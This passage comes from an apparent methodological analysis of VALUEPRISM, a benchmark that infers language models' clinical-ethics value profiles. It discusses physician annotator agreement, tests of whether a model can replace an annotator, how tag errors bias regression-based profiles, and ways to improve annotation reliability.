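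The blind re-annotation gives a rough comparison. Physicians who couldn't see the benchmark's tags matched them 70% of the time, so one blind set of tags for all 50 cases would differ from the benchmark on about 120 of the 400. Those differences would almost certainly be spread over many more than 18 cases, because fitting them into 18 would require nearly seven of the eight tags in each to differ. Physicians tagging blind would probably have matched the original GPT-5.2 tags less often, because the 70% measures agreement with tags that physicians had already revised.

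This gap may reflect deference to the model, or tolerance, since a reviewer may approve any tag that seems defensible. To measure how much the displayed tags influence reviewers, researchers could select tags that could reasonably go either way, then show half of the reviewers GPT-5.2's tag and the other half a plausible alternative. If reviewers judged independently, both groups would choose similar tags. Any tendency to keep the displayed tag would measure the combined effect of deference and tolerance. Asking reviewers afterwards whether they would also have accepted the other tag would help to distinguish the two.

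### Checking a tag and choosing one

Chandak and colleagues also used a model to tag the explanations that models gave for their choices. They wanted to know whether a response discusses the values on both sides of a dilemma before recommending an option. GPT-4.1 mini read each sentence that went beyond the facts of the case and marked which of the four values, if any, the sentence expressed.

Two people then independently checked the tags on 1,119 sentences. One found the tags justified in 85.6% of sentences and the other in 85.5%, and they agreed on 92.7%. Reviewers with these approval rates would agree on about 75% of sentences by chance, so kappa is about 0.71. Kappa was close to zero in *Value Kaleidoscope*, where the data were also skewed because crowdworkers approved almost everything. Here, each reviewer rejected the tags on about 160 sentences, and roughly 120 of those were the same,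 so they evidently had a similar idea of what makes a tag unjustified.

In the rejected tags, the classifier had sometimes assigned a value to a routine follow-up plan, a prognosis or a statement about the law that had no clear connection to that value. It had also tagged headings, and references to compassion or dignity that did not clearly express any of the four principles.

However, the reviewers did not look for missing tags. Suppose a sentence warns that forcing treatment on a patient would override her wishes and traumatize her. If the classifier marks only autonomy, a reviewer can approve that tag even though nonmaleficence is missing. A classifier could miss half the values in a text and still get a perfect score if every tag it assigned was justified. The classifier assigned no tags to 184 of the sentences, which left the reviewers nothing to reject. If both approved all 184, the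 first reviewer's approval rate for the remaining sentences was about 83%.

Missing tags matter a great deal when annotators start from a blank matrix, because most disagreements between physicians over VALUEPRISM were about whether to write "neutral" or something else. Checking only the values the classifier has marked can't reveal the ones it missed. The 86% figure therefore estimates how often the displayed tags are acceptable. It doesn't show that the reviewers would have produced the same tags themselves, and comparing it with the 70% for blind tags would be misleading because the 86% is for sentences and the 70% is for whole options. For a fair comparison, the same people would tag a random half of the sentences from scratch and check the classifier's tags on the other half.

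### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Physicians disagree with one another, so a model's agreement with a physician should be compared with the agreement between physicians. A model that matches a physician on 55% of tags does nearly as well as a second physician who would match on 59%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a formal test, which needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

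The test sets aside one annotator at a time and asks whether the model or that annotator better matches the rest. Suppose two physicians tag an option "promotes" and a third tags it "neutral", while the model writes "promotes". With the third physician set aside, the model matches both of the others and the third physician matches neither, so the model does better. With one of the first two set aside, the model and that physician each match one of the two remaining physicians, and the result is a tie. Repeating this for every item gives two proportions for each physician:

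- ρ(model), the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the physician does
- ρ(physician), the share on which the physician matches them at least as well as the model does

The model beats a physician if ρ(model) is greater than ρ(physician) − ε by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε is included because models are cheaper than people. A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

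Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more. With enough items, a model with a proportion of 75% could therefore beat an expert with 90%. This makes the test most lenient when the model is compared with the annotators whose judgment is hardest to replace. The larger allowance may be sensible for saving money, but a team that wants to draw conclusions about values from the tags could reasonably choose a smaller one.

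Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. In one dataset, where annotators assessed ten aspects of the emotional support that models offer to queer young people, all the models passed on sensitivity but failed on four other aspects. Models that tag clinical values should likewise be tested on each value separately, since a model could be good enough at tagging autonomy but not justice.

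The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which is difficult with busy physicians. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) very probably rises by no more than a tenth. If three-physician panels had an alpha of 0.527, the figure from VALUEPRISM's re-annotation, disagreement could rise by 0.1 × (1 − 0.527), or about 0.05, so alpha could fall to about 0.48.

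Omar and colleagues chose the best prompting method for each model, but models still passed in only 95 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. On Scruples, a dataset of moral judgments, the human annotators' alpha was 0.38. Replacing one of the three human labels with a model's raised alpha to 0.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and lowered it to 0.08 for a small Llama model. Language models therefore differ too much to be judged as a group on whether they can annotate moral questions.

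VALUEPRISM does not yet have enough data for either test. Only seven of its cases have three blind ratings, which gives 56 choice-value pairs, and pairs from the same case are not independent. Running either test would require a third physician to tag the other 43 cases.

When human annotators disagree strongly, a model is less likely to pass the original test, because the remaining annotators are too inconsistent to show who matches them better. In the newer test the allowance grows with disagreement, and in simulations even a model that answered at random sometimes passed once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. VALUEPRISM's overall alpha is well above this, but the alpha for an individual value could be lower.

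Passing also means less when annotators understand a value differently. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model in their test always gives the majority's label. If two of three physicians think justice is only about scarce resources, a model that labels cases as they do will score better than the physician who understands justice more broadly. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group of annotators, or failing models that raise agreement too much. Neither test can show whether the majority is right, or detect an error that the model and the humans share.

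For the same reason, the human annotators have to work without seeing the model's tags. Suppose a model matches physicians on 50% of tags and two physicians match each other on 59%, so the model is the worse annotator. If the physicians see the model's tags first, and each independently adopts the displayed tag half the time, the model's agreement with a physician rises to 75%, while agreement between two physicians rises only to about 65%. Because the physicians copied some of its tags, the model now looks like the better annotator.

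### Breaking the circle

To test whether self-tagging matters, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could each tag all 50 VALUEPRISM cases. Calculating each model's profile from each set of tags would give nine profiles, three of them based on the model's own tags. If models consistently looked closer to the physicians, or more single-minded, on their own tags than on the others', the difference would measure the effect of self-tagging.

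A newer version from the same family would be a weaker check. When Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it changed the majority recommendation in only six of the 50 cases and gave beneficence a weight of 69%, almost the same as GPT-5.2's. Models from different families also share many errors, so agreement between all three sets of tags would not show that the tags are correct.

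Avoiding circularity requires annotators who choose value tags without first seeing any. VALUEPRISM's re-annotators worked blind, but they had helped to construct or approve the benchmark, so they may have remembered some of the cases. Physicians with no part in the project would be better. In the rare-disease study, blind annotation of even a random sample of the 208 cases would show how often people choose the intended pair of values. Researchers could also use that sample to correct statistically for errors in the remaining labels.

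Blind tags on the finished cases can't show what the filters removed, so physicians would also need to tag a random sample of the discarded drafts, without knowing which drafts had passed. If they often found a clear conflict where GPT-5.2 had failed to produce a valid matrix, the benchmark would be missing dilemmas that physicians recognize.

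## How disagreement over tags limits what choices can reveal

GPT-5.2's profile, with 68% on beneficence and 6% on autonomy, combines the model's choices with the benchmark's tags. The calculation treats every tag as correct, so changing a disputed tag can change the profile even when the model's choices stay the same.

### From choices to a value profile

The calculation starts with the share of answers that favour option 1 in each of the 50 cases. A language model answers each case ten times, the pooled physicians supply 25 answers per case, and an individual physician supplies one. Chandak and colleagues fit a logistic regression to these shares:

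log(p / (1 − p)) = w(A)Δ(A) + w(B)Δ(B) + w(N)Δ(N) + w(J)Δ(J)

Here p is the probability of choosing option 1, each Δ is an entry of the value-difference vector, and each w is the unknown weight on one of the four values. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and 1.39 when p is 80%. Fitting finds the four weights that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose someone's weights are 0.7 for beneficence and 0.1 for each of the other values. In the psychiatric case, if discharge counts as a failure to help and to prevent harm, the vector for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice is (−2, 2, 2, −1). The log-odds are 1.3, which means a 79% chance of choosing the hold. If discharge counts only as respecting the refusal, the vector is (−2, 1, 1, −1) and the chance drops to 62%. The regression estimates weights from choices, so the same choices would produce different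 weights under the two readings.

Many regressions also have an intercept, which here would capture a general preference for option 1. Chandak and colleagues leave it out because they randomized which option came first.

A second step converts the weights into a profile, using a formula called softmax:

π(v) = exp(w(v)/T) / [exp(w(A)/T) + exp(w(B)/T) + exp(w(N)/T) + exp(w(J)/T)]

The result is four positive shares that sum to one. The temperature T controls how strongly differences between weights affect the shares. At VALUEPRISM's temperature of 0.262, a value gets twice the share of another if its weight is 0.18 higher. In the example, beneficence gets 77% and each of the other three values gets about 8%.

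Only the differences between weights affect the profile. Someone who cares strongly and equally about all four values gets 25% for each, and so does someone whose choices have nothing to do with the tags. The profile also depends on how predictably a person follows their priorities. If all four weights in the example double, beneficence rises from 77% to 97%, and if they halve, it falls to 51%. Wrong tags can make choices look less predictable than they are, which makes someone who consistently favors one value seem to have balanced priorities.

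Chandak and colleagues picked the temperature by simulation. They created 500 synthetic decision-makers with known priorities, had each make 100 choices per case, and looked for the temperature that best recovered those priorities. The average distance between the true and recovered profiles was 0.013, on the same 0-to-1 measure they use to compare models with physicians. But the synthetic decision-makers chose according to the benchmark's own tags, so every tag was correct by construction and the 0.013 doesn't include any error from the tags.

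### One wrong tag in five

Suppose that, in a simpler benchmark, one option in every case serves autonomy and the other serves beneficence. A chooser picks the autonomy option 80% of the time, but an annotator swaps the two tags in a random 20% of cases. According to the tags, the chooser would then pick autonomy about 68% of the time.

Out of 100 cases, the annotator tags 80 correctly, and the chooser picks autonomy in 64 of those. In the 20 cases with reversed tags, the chooser picks beneficence four times, and these choices count as choices for autonomy. Autonomy's observed share is therefore 68% instead of 80%, and the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75. In VALUEPRISM's coding, with entries of 2 and −2 and the same temperature, autonomy's share of the two-value profile would drop from 93% to 81%.

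Adding cases narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the estimate. With 50 cases, the 95% margin of error around 68% is about 13 percentage points, so the interval includes the true figure. With 5,000 cases, the margin is 1.3 points, and the interval excludes it.

In general, if the annotator reverses a proportion e of the cases, the observed share q and the true share p are related by

q = 0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

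A researcher who knew e could solve for p. But if e could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, an observed share of 68% is compatible with a true share between 72.5% and 95%.

Reversals always pull this estimate toward 50%. But most disagreements over VALUEPRISM's tags were about whether to write "neutral", and those can push the estimate away from 50%. Suppose the correct autonomy entry is always 2 or −2, but in half of the cases the annotator writes "neutral" for the option that violates autonomy, which shrinks the entry to 1 or −1. The chooser picks the autonomy option 80% of the time in both halves. If autonomy is the only value in the regression, its weight rises from 0.69 to about 0.86, because the regression has to fit equally one-sided choices with smaller entries.

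### Errors across four correlated values

When the regression includes several values, errors in one value's tags can also change the weights of the others. According to *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025), random error in one predictor in a linear regression typically biases every coefficient, unless that predictor is uncorrelated with the rest. VALUEPRISM's entries are probably correlated, because the rules for tag matrices require at least one value to favour each option.

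The size of the bias is easy to work out for two values in a linear regression. Let their true weights be β₁ and β₂, let both have a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the first value's entries contain random noise with variance s, the estimated weights settle at

b₁ = β₁(1 − ρ²) / (1 + s − ρ²)

b₂ = β₂ + β₁ρs / (1 + s − ρ²)

The table applies these formulas to a chooser who gives beneficence a weight of 1 and another value a weight of 0.5. Only the beneficence tags contain noise, with s = 0.5.

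| Correlation between the two values | Estimated weight on beneficence (true weight 1) | Estimated weight on the other value (true weight 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When the two values tend to favour the same option, some of beneficence's influence on the choices is wrongly attributed to the accurately tagged value. In the last row, that value even appears to matter more than beneficence, although the chooser cares about it half as much. When the values tend to favour opposite options, the chooser's concern for beneficence looks like indifference to the other value. All of this bias comes from random errors in the tags of a single value, whereas VALUEPRISM has four values whose tags may all contain errors.

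The same pattern appears in real medical data. In *Random measurement error*, Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) used records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease and treated the recorded measurements as exact. They then added random noise to some of the measurements and re-estimated how strongly systolic blood pressure predicts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Noise in either systolic pressure or diastolic pressure, another variable in the regression, made the association look weaker. When they replaced diastolic pressure with the ankle-brachial index (which compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm), noise in the index made the association look stronger. Higher diastolic pressure and a higher index both went with fewer events in these regressions, but systolic pressure was positively correlated with diastolic pressure (0.65) and negatively with the index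 (−0.17). The formula for b₂ gives the right direction for noise in diastolic pressure and for noise in the index.

Brakenhoff and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to claim that random error makes their estimates conservative unless they have checked. Likewise, a team measuring a model's value profile can't assume that bad tags have only understated its preference for beneficence.

The formulas are only a guide to VALUEPRISM. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, there is no exact formula for the bias in a logistic regression, although the linear result for a single predictor is a fair approximation when the effect or the error is small. Tags also have only three levels, so errors depend on the correct tag. An annotator can mistake "promotes" only for a lower level and "violates" only for a higher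 one. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that the usual shrinkage result need not apply to misclassified categories. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* explains a similar result from medical statistics for exposures sorted into three levels. If random mistakes occur only between the upper two levels, the estimated effect of either level compared with the lowest can move toward zero or away from it.

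In simulations for *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), misclassifying one predictor caused more bias as its correlation with another increased. A benchmark in which autonomy and nonmaleficence nearly always favoured opposite options would therefore be poorly suited to measuring the weight given to each, even if few of its tags were wrong.

### Recalculating with physicians' tags

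Chandak and colleagues tested how much VALUEPRISM's profiles depend on its tags. They kept every recorded choice and the same temperature, but used tags from the blind re-annotation wherever more than half of a case's annotators agreed on one. In the 43 cases with two annotators, both had to choose the same tag.

| Physicians' tags | Choice-value pairs | Tag used in the recalculation |
|---|---|---|
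| Majority chose the original tag | 220 | Original |
| Majority chose a different tag | 38 | New |
| No majority | 142 | Original |

Although only 9.5% of the tags changed, just six of the 12 models kept the same highest-ranked value, and only two kept the same order for all four values. If the new tags had shuffled each model's values at random, about three models would have kept their top value, and each model would have had a 1 in 24 chance of keeping the full order. The original rankings therefore match the new ones more often than chance would predict, but they are too sensitive to changes in the tags to rely on for any single model.

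Some changes in order matter little. GPT-5.2 had 14% on justice and 12% on nonmaleficence, a gap too small for their order to mean much. Changes in the top value are harder to dismiss, and the new tags changed it for six models. Only six models originally had leads of 16 points or less, ranging from Grok 4, with beneficence 3 points ahead of justice, to DeepSeek Chat, with justice 16 points ahead of autonomy. If those were the six that changed, the largest lead overturned was DeepSeek Chat's 16 points. Otherwise, the new tags overturned at least one lead of 20 points or more.

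The changes in order also show that the new tags did more than scale every weight by the same factor. Halving all of GPT-5.2's weights would reduce beneficence from 68% to 46% and raise autonomy from 6% to 14%, but leave the four values in the same order.

The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians was more stable. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones, was 0.788. For 12 models, which form 66 pairs, this means that 59 pairs kept their order and seven switched. Some switches may be trivial, because five pairs of models originally had distances within 0.002 of each other. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large remained the closest to the physicians, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro remained the furthest.

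One likely reason is that every profile uses the same tags, so tagging errors distort all the profiles in partly similar ways. If a wrong tag lowers the autonomy weight for both the physicians and a model, the distance between them may barely change. The distortions don't cancel completely, though. In the formula for b₂, the bias depends on β₁, so errors in the beneficence tags distort a chooser's profile more if the chooser cares a lot about beneficence. A distance also contains less information than a profile, since a model could stay equally far from the physicians while the value it overweights changes from beneficence to justice.

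### How the recalculation understates disagreement

The 142 pairs without a majority kept their original tags, as if the physicians had confirmed them. But at least one physician must have rejected the original tag in each of these pairs, because the two or three physicians who judged the pair all chose different tags, and at most one of those could match the original. A majority chose a different tag in another 38 pairs, so at least one physician rejected the original tag in at least 180 of the 400 pairs (45%).

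Where the physicians reached a majority, they rejected 38 of 258 original tags, or about 15%. At that rate, settling the other 142 pairs would change about 21 more tags, for a total of about 59. The true total would probably be higher because physicians found it hardest to agree on those 142 pairs.

As shown earlier, a single physician's blind tags would differ from the benchmark on about 120 of the 400, roughly three times as many as the recalculation changed. Chandak and colleagues did not fit a separate profile for each annotator, so the shifts they report are better read as the effect of disputes that physicians could settle than as the full range of profiles that reasonable tags could produce.

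### Removing tags at random

In another test, Chandak and colleagues simulated errors by resetting a random fraction of the "promotes" and "violates" tags to "neutral". They then recalculated the profiles and measured how much each value's share changed. The table shows the average change in percentage points across the 12 models and 20 simulated sets of errors.

| Value | 5% of non-neutral tags removed | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
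|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Beneficence | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Nonmaleficence | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Justice | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of the four | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

Autonomy moves least in every column, but this may reflect its small share rather than less important tags. The models' average shares are 40% for beneficence, 24% for justice, 19% for nonmaleficence and 16% for autonomy, and the sizes of the movements follow the same order. A small share has less room to fall, and the softmax formula changes it by fewer points for a given change in weight.

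The ranking of models by distance from the physicians was surprisingly sensitive to changes in the tags. Removing 5% of the non-neutral tags gave an average tau of 0.791, almost the same as the physicians' 38 changes. Judging by the number of values engaged in each case, the benchmark has between 157 and 314 non-neutral tags, so 5% is only about eight to 16. Removing 30% lowered tau to 0.55, which means about 15 of the 66 pairs of models switched places.

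The simulation only removes tags, and it does so at random across all four values. Real disagreements can also add tags, since physicians sometimes write "promotes" or "violates" where the benchmark has "neutral", and they can be concentrated in one value. A physician who thinks justice is only about scarce resources, for example, would remove many justice tags and leave the others alone. The 38 physician changes are equal in number to 12% to 24% of the non-neutral tags, for which the simulation gives an average movement of about 4 to 6 points. Yet the physicians' changes overturned a lead of at least 16 points in one model, so at least one value must have moved by 8 points or more. A small average is compatible with one movement this large, so the averages in the table are not a margin of error for any particular model.

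### What the published intervals leave out

Chandak and colleagues estimate GPT-5.2's distance from the physicians at 0.176, with a 95% interval from 0.140 to 0.216. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the 25 physicians and recalculating the pooled profile. It shows how much the distance might change with a different panel, but every resample uses the same tags and the same 50 cases.

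The team treats a model's own profile as nearly certain because the model gives almost the same answers every time. That consistency makes the choices certain, but the profile would still change if other physicians had supplied the tags or if the benchmark had contained 50 different dilemmas. A fuller interval would include both sources of variation and would be wider unless they were negligible.

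The repeated answers cause another problem in the test of whether a decision-maker has any priorities. The test compares the fitted weights with four equal ones, and it found a significant difference for ten of the 12 models and 11 of the 25 physicians. It treats a model's ten answers to a case as ten separate observations. If a model never changes its answer to a case, its test statistic is ten times as large as it would be with one answer per case. The cutoff for significance is about 7.8, so a pattern that would score only 0.8 for a physician could be significant for a model. Some models may therefore have less distinct priorities than the test suggests, even if all the tags are right.

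Noise in the physicians' profiles can also make unusual models look ordinary. Each physician's profile is based on 50 single answers, so some of the spread between physicians comes from estimation error. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the physicians' distances. When the team used a hierarchical statistical model, which pulls each physician's profile toward the group average, four of those eight had a probability above 0.85 of being further out than 95% of the physicians.

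### Does disagreement cap precision?

Two physicians give the same tag only 59% of the time, but this does not necessarily prevent a profile based on such tags from being very precise. Machine learning researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest accuracy a system can reach. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this claim with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two annotators gave yes-or-no answers, and the probability of a "yes" depended on a single number for each item. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels then answered 100 new items. Its average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators themselves.

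The model did better because the annotators' errors were random. It learned the rule behind their answers and always gave the more probable answer. Random tag errors can average out in the same way, so low agreement doesn't cap precision when the disagreement comes from independent errors. In the earlier example with 20% reversals, two independent annotators would agree on only 68% of cases, but a majority vote of 15 would be wrong in 0.4% of them, and the log-odds would recover from 0.75 to 1.37.

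In simulations, Richie and colleagues also found that a model could agree with two annotators better than they agreed with each other when the annotators had different thresholds for saying yes. This could also happen in VALUEPRISM, where physicians may differ over how much involvement counts as "meaningful". But the simulations measured success by agreement with the annotators, and a model can achieve that with a threshold between theirs, which isn't necessarily more correct than either one. Someone who wants to know whether justice affects a model's choices still has to decide how much involvement counts.

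Conceptual differences don't average out. For the 25-week newborn, the hopeful annotator scored continuing ventilation 2 for beneficence and the bleak annotator scored it −2. The average is 0, which would mean that beneficence favours neither option, and both annotators would reject that. A majority vote would make the tag depend on how many hopeful and bleak physicians the team happened to recruit.

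In a variation on the two-value example, suppose that 30 of 100 cases are like the earlier one in which a daughter requests treatment that her father refused in advance. One group of physicians tags granting her request as the option that supports autonomy, and another group tags honouring his refusal. In 80% of the disputed cases and 80% of the undisputed ones, a chooser picks the option that the first group tags with autonomy. By the second group's tags, the same chooser favours autonomy in only 62% of cases (80% of the 70 undisputed ones and 20% of the 30 disputed ones). Thousands of annotators from each group would confirm both figures without closing the gap.

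So conceptual disagreement does cap precision, but only for statements about autonomy in general, not for statements about autonomy as one group understands it. Some general statements also hold despite the disagreement. In this example, the chooser favours autonomy more often than not on either understanding, so only the strength of the preference is in dispute.

VALUEPRISM's re-annotation compared physicians only with one another and with the benchmark, so it can't show how much of their disagreement is conceptual and how much comes from slips. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, criticizes the usual assumption that annotators vary only because of noise around one true label, since an item may have several plausible answers. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring how often annotators agree with their own earlier labels as well as with each other. If physicians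 repeated 95% of their own tags but matched a colleague on only 59%, most of their disagreement would be stable, and adding more physicians would do little to remove it. If they repeated only 60% of their own tags, most of the disagreement would come from slips.

Even errors that aren't conceptual may follow a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, show that machine learning can tolerate unreliable labels if the disagreement looks like random noise. When the disagreement follows a pattern, a system can learn the pattern as if it were real, and its measured performance looks better than it should. The same could happen with value profiles. Suppose annotators tend to write "promotes beneficence" for whichever option involves more treatment, whether or not the patient would benefit. A model that simply chooses more treatment would then appear to value beneficence.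 The regression would fit its choices well, and adding more annotators with the same habit would only make the mistaken profile look more certain.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers often release new versions, so people will want to know whether a new model's priorities differ from the old one's. Chandak and colleagues' rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol shows roughly how large such differences can be. The table compares the differences between the two versions with the average shifts that removing tags alone produced, all in percentage points.

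| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0 | 68.7 | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Change between versions | +5.9 | +1.1 | +1.2 | −8.3 |
| Average movement with 10% of tags removed | 2.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Average movement with 30% of tags removed | 4.6 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 8.7 |

The four values changed by 4.1 points on average, which is between the average movements at 10% and 20% removal. The changes for beneficence and nonmaleficence are too small to mean much. Autonomy changed by more than the average movement at 30% removal, and justice by almost as much. The two profiles are 0.020 apart. Chandak and colleagues estimated the physicians' priorities with two methods, using the same choices and tags, and got profiles that were 0.019 apart.

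Tag errors could not have created the whole difference between the two profiles. Both profiles use the same cases and tags, so if the two versions had made identical choices, their profiles would be identical however bad the tags were. But their majority recommendations differed in six of the 50 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was also more consistent, giving the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 46 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2.

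The tags determine how to interpret those changes. Suppose that in one of the six cases the older version chose an option tagged as promoting justice and nonmaleficence, and the newer version chose the other option. The switch counts against both values. But if a physician would have tagged the first option as neutral on justice, the switch should count only against nonmaleficence. With so few changed recommendations, the apparent fall in justice from 14% to 6% could depend on a handful of justice tags. Checking the tags in those six cases would quickly show whether it does.

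GPT-5.6 Sol's distance from the physicians is 0.141, down from 0.176 for the older version and just under 0.147, the cutoff above which Chandak and colleagues call a model an outlier. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol has become a typical member of the panel, because both versions' 95% intervals include the cutoff (the newer version's runs from 0.112 to 0.174), even without allowing for any uncertainty in the tags.

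The gap in autonomy is more robust. GPT-5.6 Sol gives autonomy 12%, compared with 44% for the pooled physicians. This 32-point difference is about seven times the average change in autonomy's share when 30% of the tags are removed at random. A systematic change in the tags might still narrow the gap, for example if requests from surrogates no longer counted as the patient's autonomy. That would also change the physicians' share, so both shares would have to be recalculated to see how much of the gap remained.

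## Raising agreement and working with the disagreement that remains

### Written rules and rater training

Before tagging begins, a team can decide whether a surrogate's request counts as the patient's autonomy. A codebook records such decisions, along with definitions, examples and rulings on borderline cases. For VALUEPRISM, the most useful entry would specify how likely or serious an effect must be before an annotator chooses a tag other than "neutral". Physicians disagreed on 41% of tags, and disputes over "neutral" account for 34 of those 41 percentage points. A rule that settled half of these disputes would raise agreement from 59% to 76%.

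Such rules are easiest to write for things that annotators can observe. Loyola University Chicago's *Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) Scoring Rubric*, designed for rating ethics consultants in simulated consultations, explains what counts as "Done", "Not Done" and "Done Incorrectly" for each item. One item is whether the consultant introduces themselves and their role, which anyone watching the video can check. It is much harder to write a rule for when an option "meaningfully engages" justice. The rubric's explanations also come from scores its expert designers agreed on, so raters who follow it learn to reproduce those experts' judgments. A codebook for value tags would likewise teach annotators to tag as its writers do, even where the writers' view of justice is open to dispute.

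Pearlman and colleagues tested how much training helps people use the Veterans Affairs tool for assessing ethics consultations. *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool* explains that raters use it to judge the quality of a written record, such as its ethical analysis and recommendations, not to tag values. Twenty-eight ethics consultants took a six-session online course, rating and discussing one or two records with the teachers in each session. Their scores matched the experts' scores more often as they gained practice, at all four levels of quality, but only a minority reached the target of 80% accuracy. They were better at telling acceptable records from unacceptable ones than at giving the exact score, and better at recognizing the best and worst records than those in between.

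An earlier test of the tool showed a similar pattern. Bioethics Today reports that inter-rater reliability was 43% when raters used four levels and 74% when they only passed or failed a record. Some of that rise is due to chance, since raters with fewer options agree by chance more often. But if these raters used the four levels about equally, agreement corrected for chance would still double, from 0.24 to 0.48. The test compared raters with one another, so its figures are not a baseline for the course.

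Merging value tags might not help in the same way. In the invented table used earlier to explain kappa, treating "promotes" and "neutral" as one tag raises raw agreement from 59% to 76% but leaves kappa at 0.38. The team would lose track of which options promote a value, and the remaining distinction would be no more reliable than before.

Training can have a much larger effect on other kinds of rating. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, raters scored junior doctors' teaching on items such as whether they "explicitly encouraged further learning". Training raised the intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient for numerical scores, from 0.04 to 0.64. The two studies used different measures, so the sizes of the improvements aren't comparable. Still, it makes sense that training would help more when raters are unsure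 what an item means than when they understand it but disagree about what good ethical analysis is.

Training takes time, and annotators who train together may learn the same mistakes. A team could check for this by giving the codebook, but not the training, to annotators at another hospital.

### Adding annotators

If annotators' errors are independent, combining the tags of several people cancels some of the errors out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k annotators from the reliability r of one:

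R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

R is the expected correlation between the average of k annotators and the average of another k from the same pool. The table starts from VALUEPRISM's alpha of 0.527.

| Annotators per case | Predicted reliability of their average | Case readings needed for 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.527 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 150 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 200 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 400 |

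The first few annotators help most. Going from one to four adds 0.29, while going from four to eight adds only 0.08 and doubles the work. VALUEPRISM's re-annotation took 107 case readings, and four physicians per case would have needed nearly twice as many. Physicians' time is also scarce. Chandak and colleagues report that choosing an option in each case took the separate panel about an hour of unpaid work, which limited the panel's size. Tagging a case takes eight judgments instead of one.

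Using alpha as r is an approximation. The formula uses the correlation between numerical scores, but this alpha measures agreement on three ordered tags, and teams often combine tags by majority vote instead of averaging them.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes independent errors around a common answer. Suppose that physicians fall into two equal groups with different ideas of justice, and that their tags correlate at 0.70 within a group and 0.35 between groups. The average is still about 0.527. Two panels of eight would then correlate at 0.95 if they came from the same group but at only 0.47 if they came from different groups, so the predicted 0.90 would be wrong in both cases. Adding annotators would not raise the correlation between the two groups above about 0.5.

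Some published reliability figures are for the average of several raters' scores. In *Assessing the Quality of Narrative Feedback in Entrustable Professional Activities*, three evaluators scored written feedback to trainee doctors from 0 to 5. The intraclass correlation for the average of their scores was 0.67 on 22 pieces of feedback. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.40 for one evaluator. A team that mistook 0.67 for the reliability of one evaluator, and then had one person score the rest, would have much noisier data than it expected.

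### Discussing until everyone agrees

The three evaluators had wanted a reliability above 0.70, so they met, went through the 22 pieces of feedback and agreed on how to score them. Each then scored a fresh sample of 24. A fresh sample is essential because people can agree on items they have already discussed without being able to score new ones consistently.

That kind of agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose two physicians each get 75% of tags right, with independent errors. (In the simple model described earlier, this accuracy produces 59% agreement.) Both are right on 56% of tags, exactly one is right on 38%, and both are wrong on 6%. They then discuss every disagreement until they settle on a tag, so their final agreement is always 100%. If they choose the right tag whenever one of them has it, 94% of the final tags are right. If they always defer to the senior physician, the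 final tags are that physician's own, and 75% are right. If the physician who is wrong always persuades the other, only 56% are right.

Discussion is still a good way to catch slips, such as overlooking a sentence about an advance refusal. Annotators can keep their original tags and write down why they changed each one, so that the team can tell corrections ("I missed the refusal") from deference ("I don't feel strongly about it"). The team can then publish the agreement measured before discussion and use the corrected tags in its analysis.

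### Keeping only the agreed cases

A team can also remove errors by dropping any tag or case on which annotators disagree. In the same simple model, tags that two physicians agree on are right 95% of the time, compared with 75% for one physician's tags. However, agreement on the remaining tags is 100% only because the team selected for it, and a third physician would match about 72% of them.

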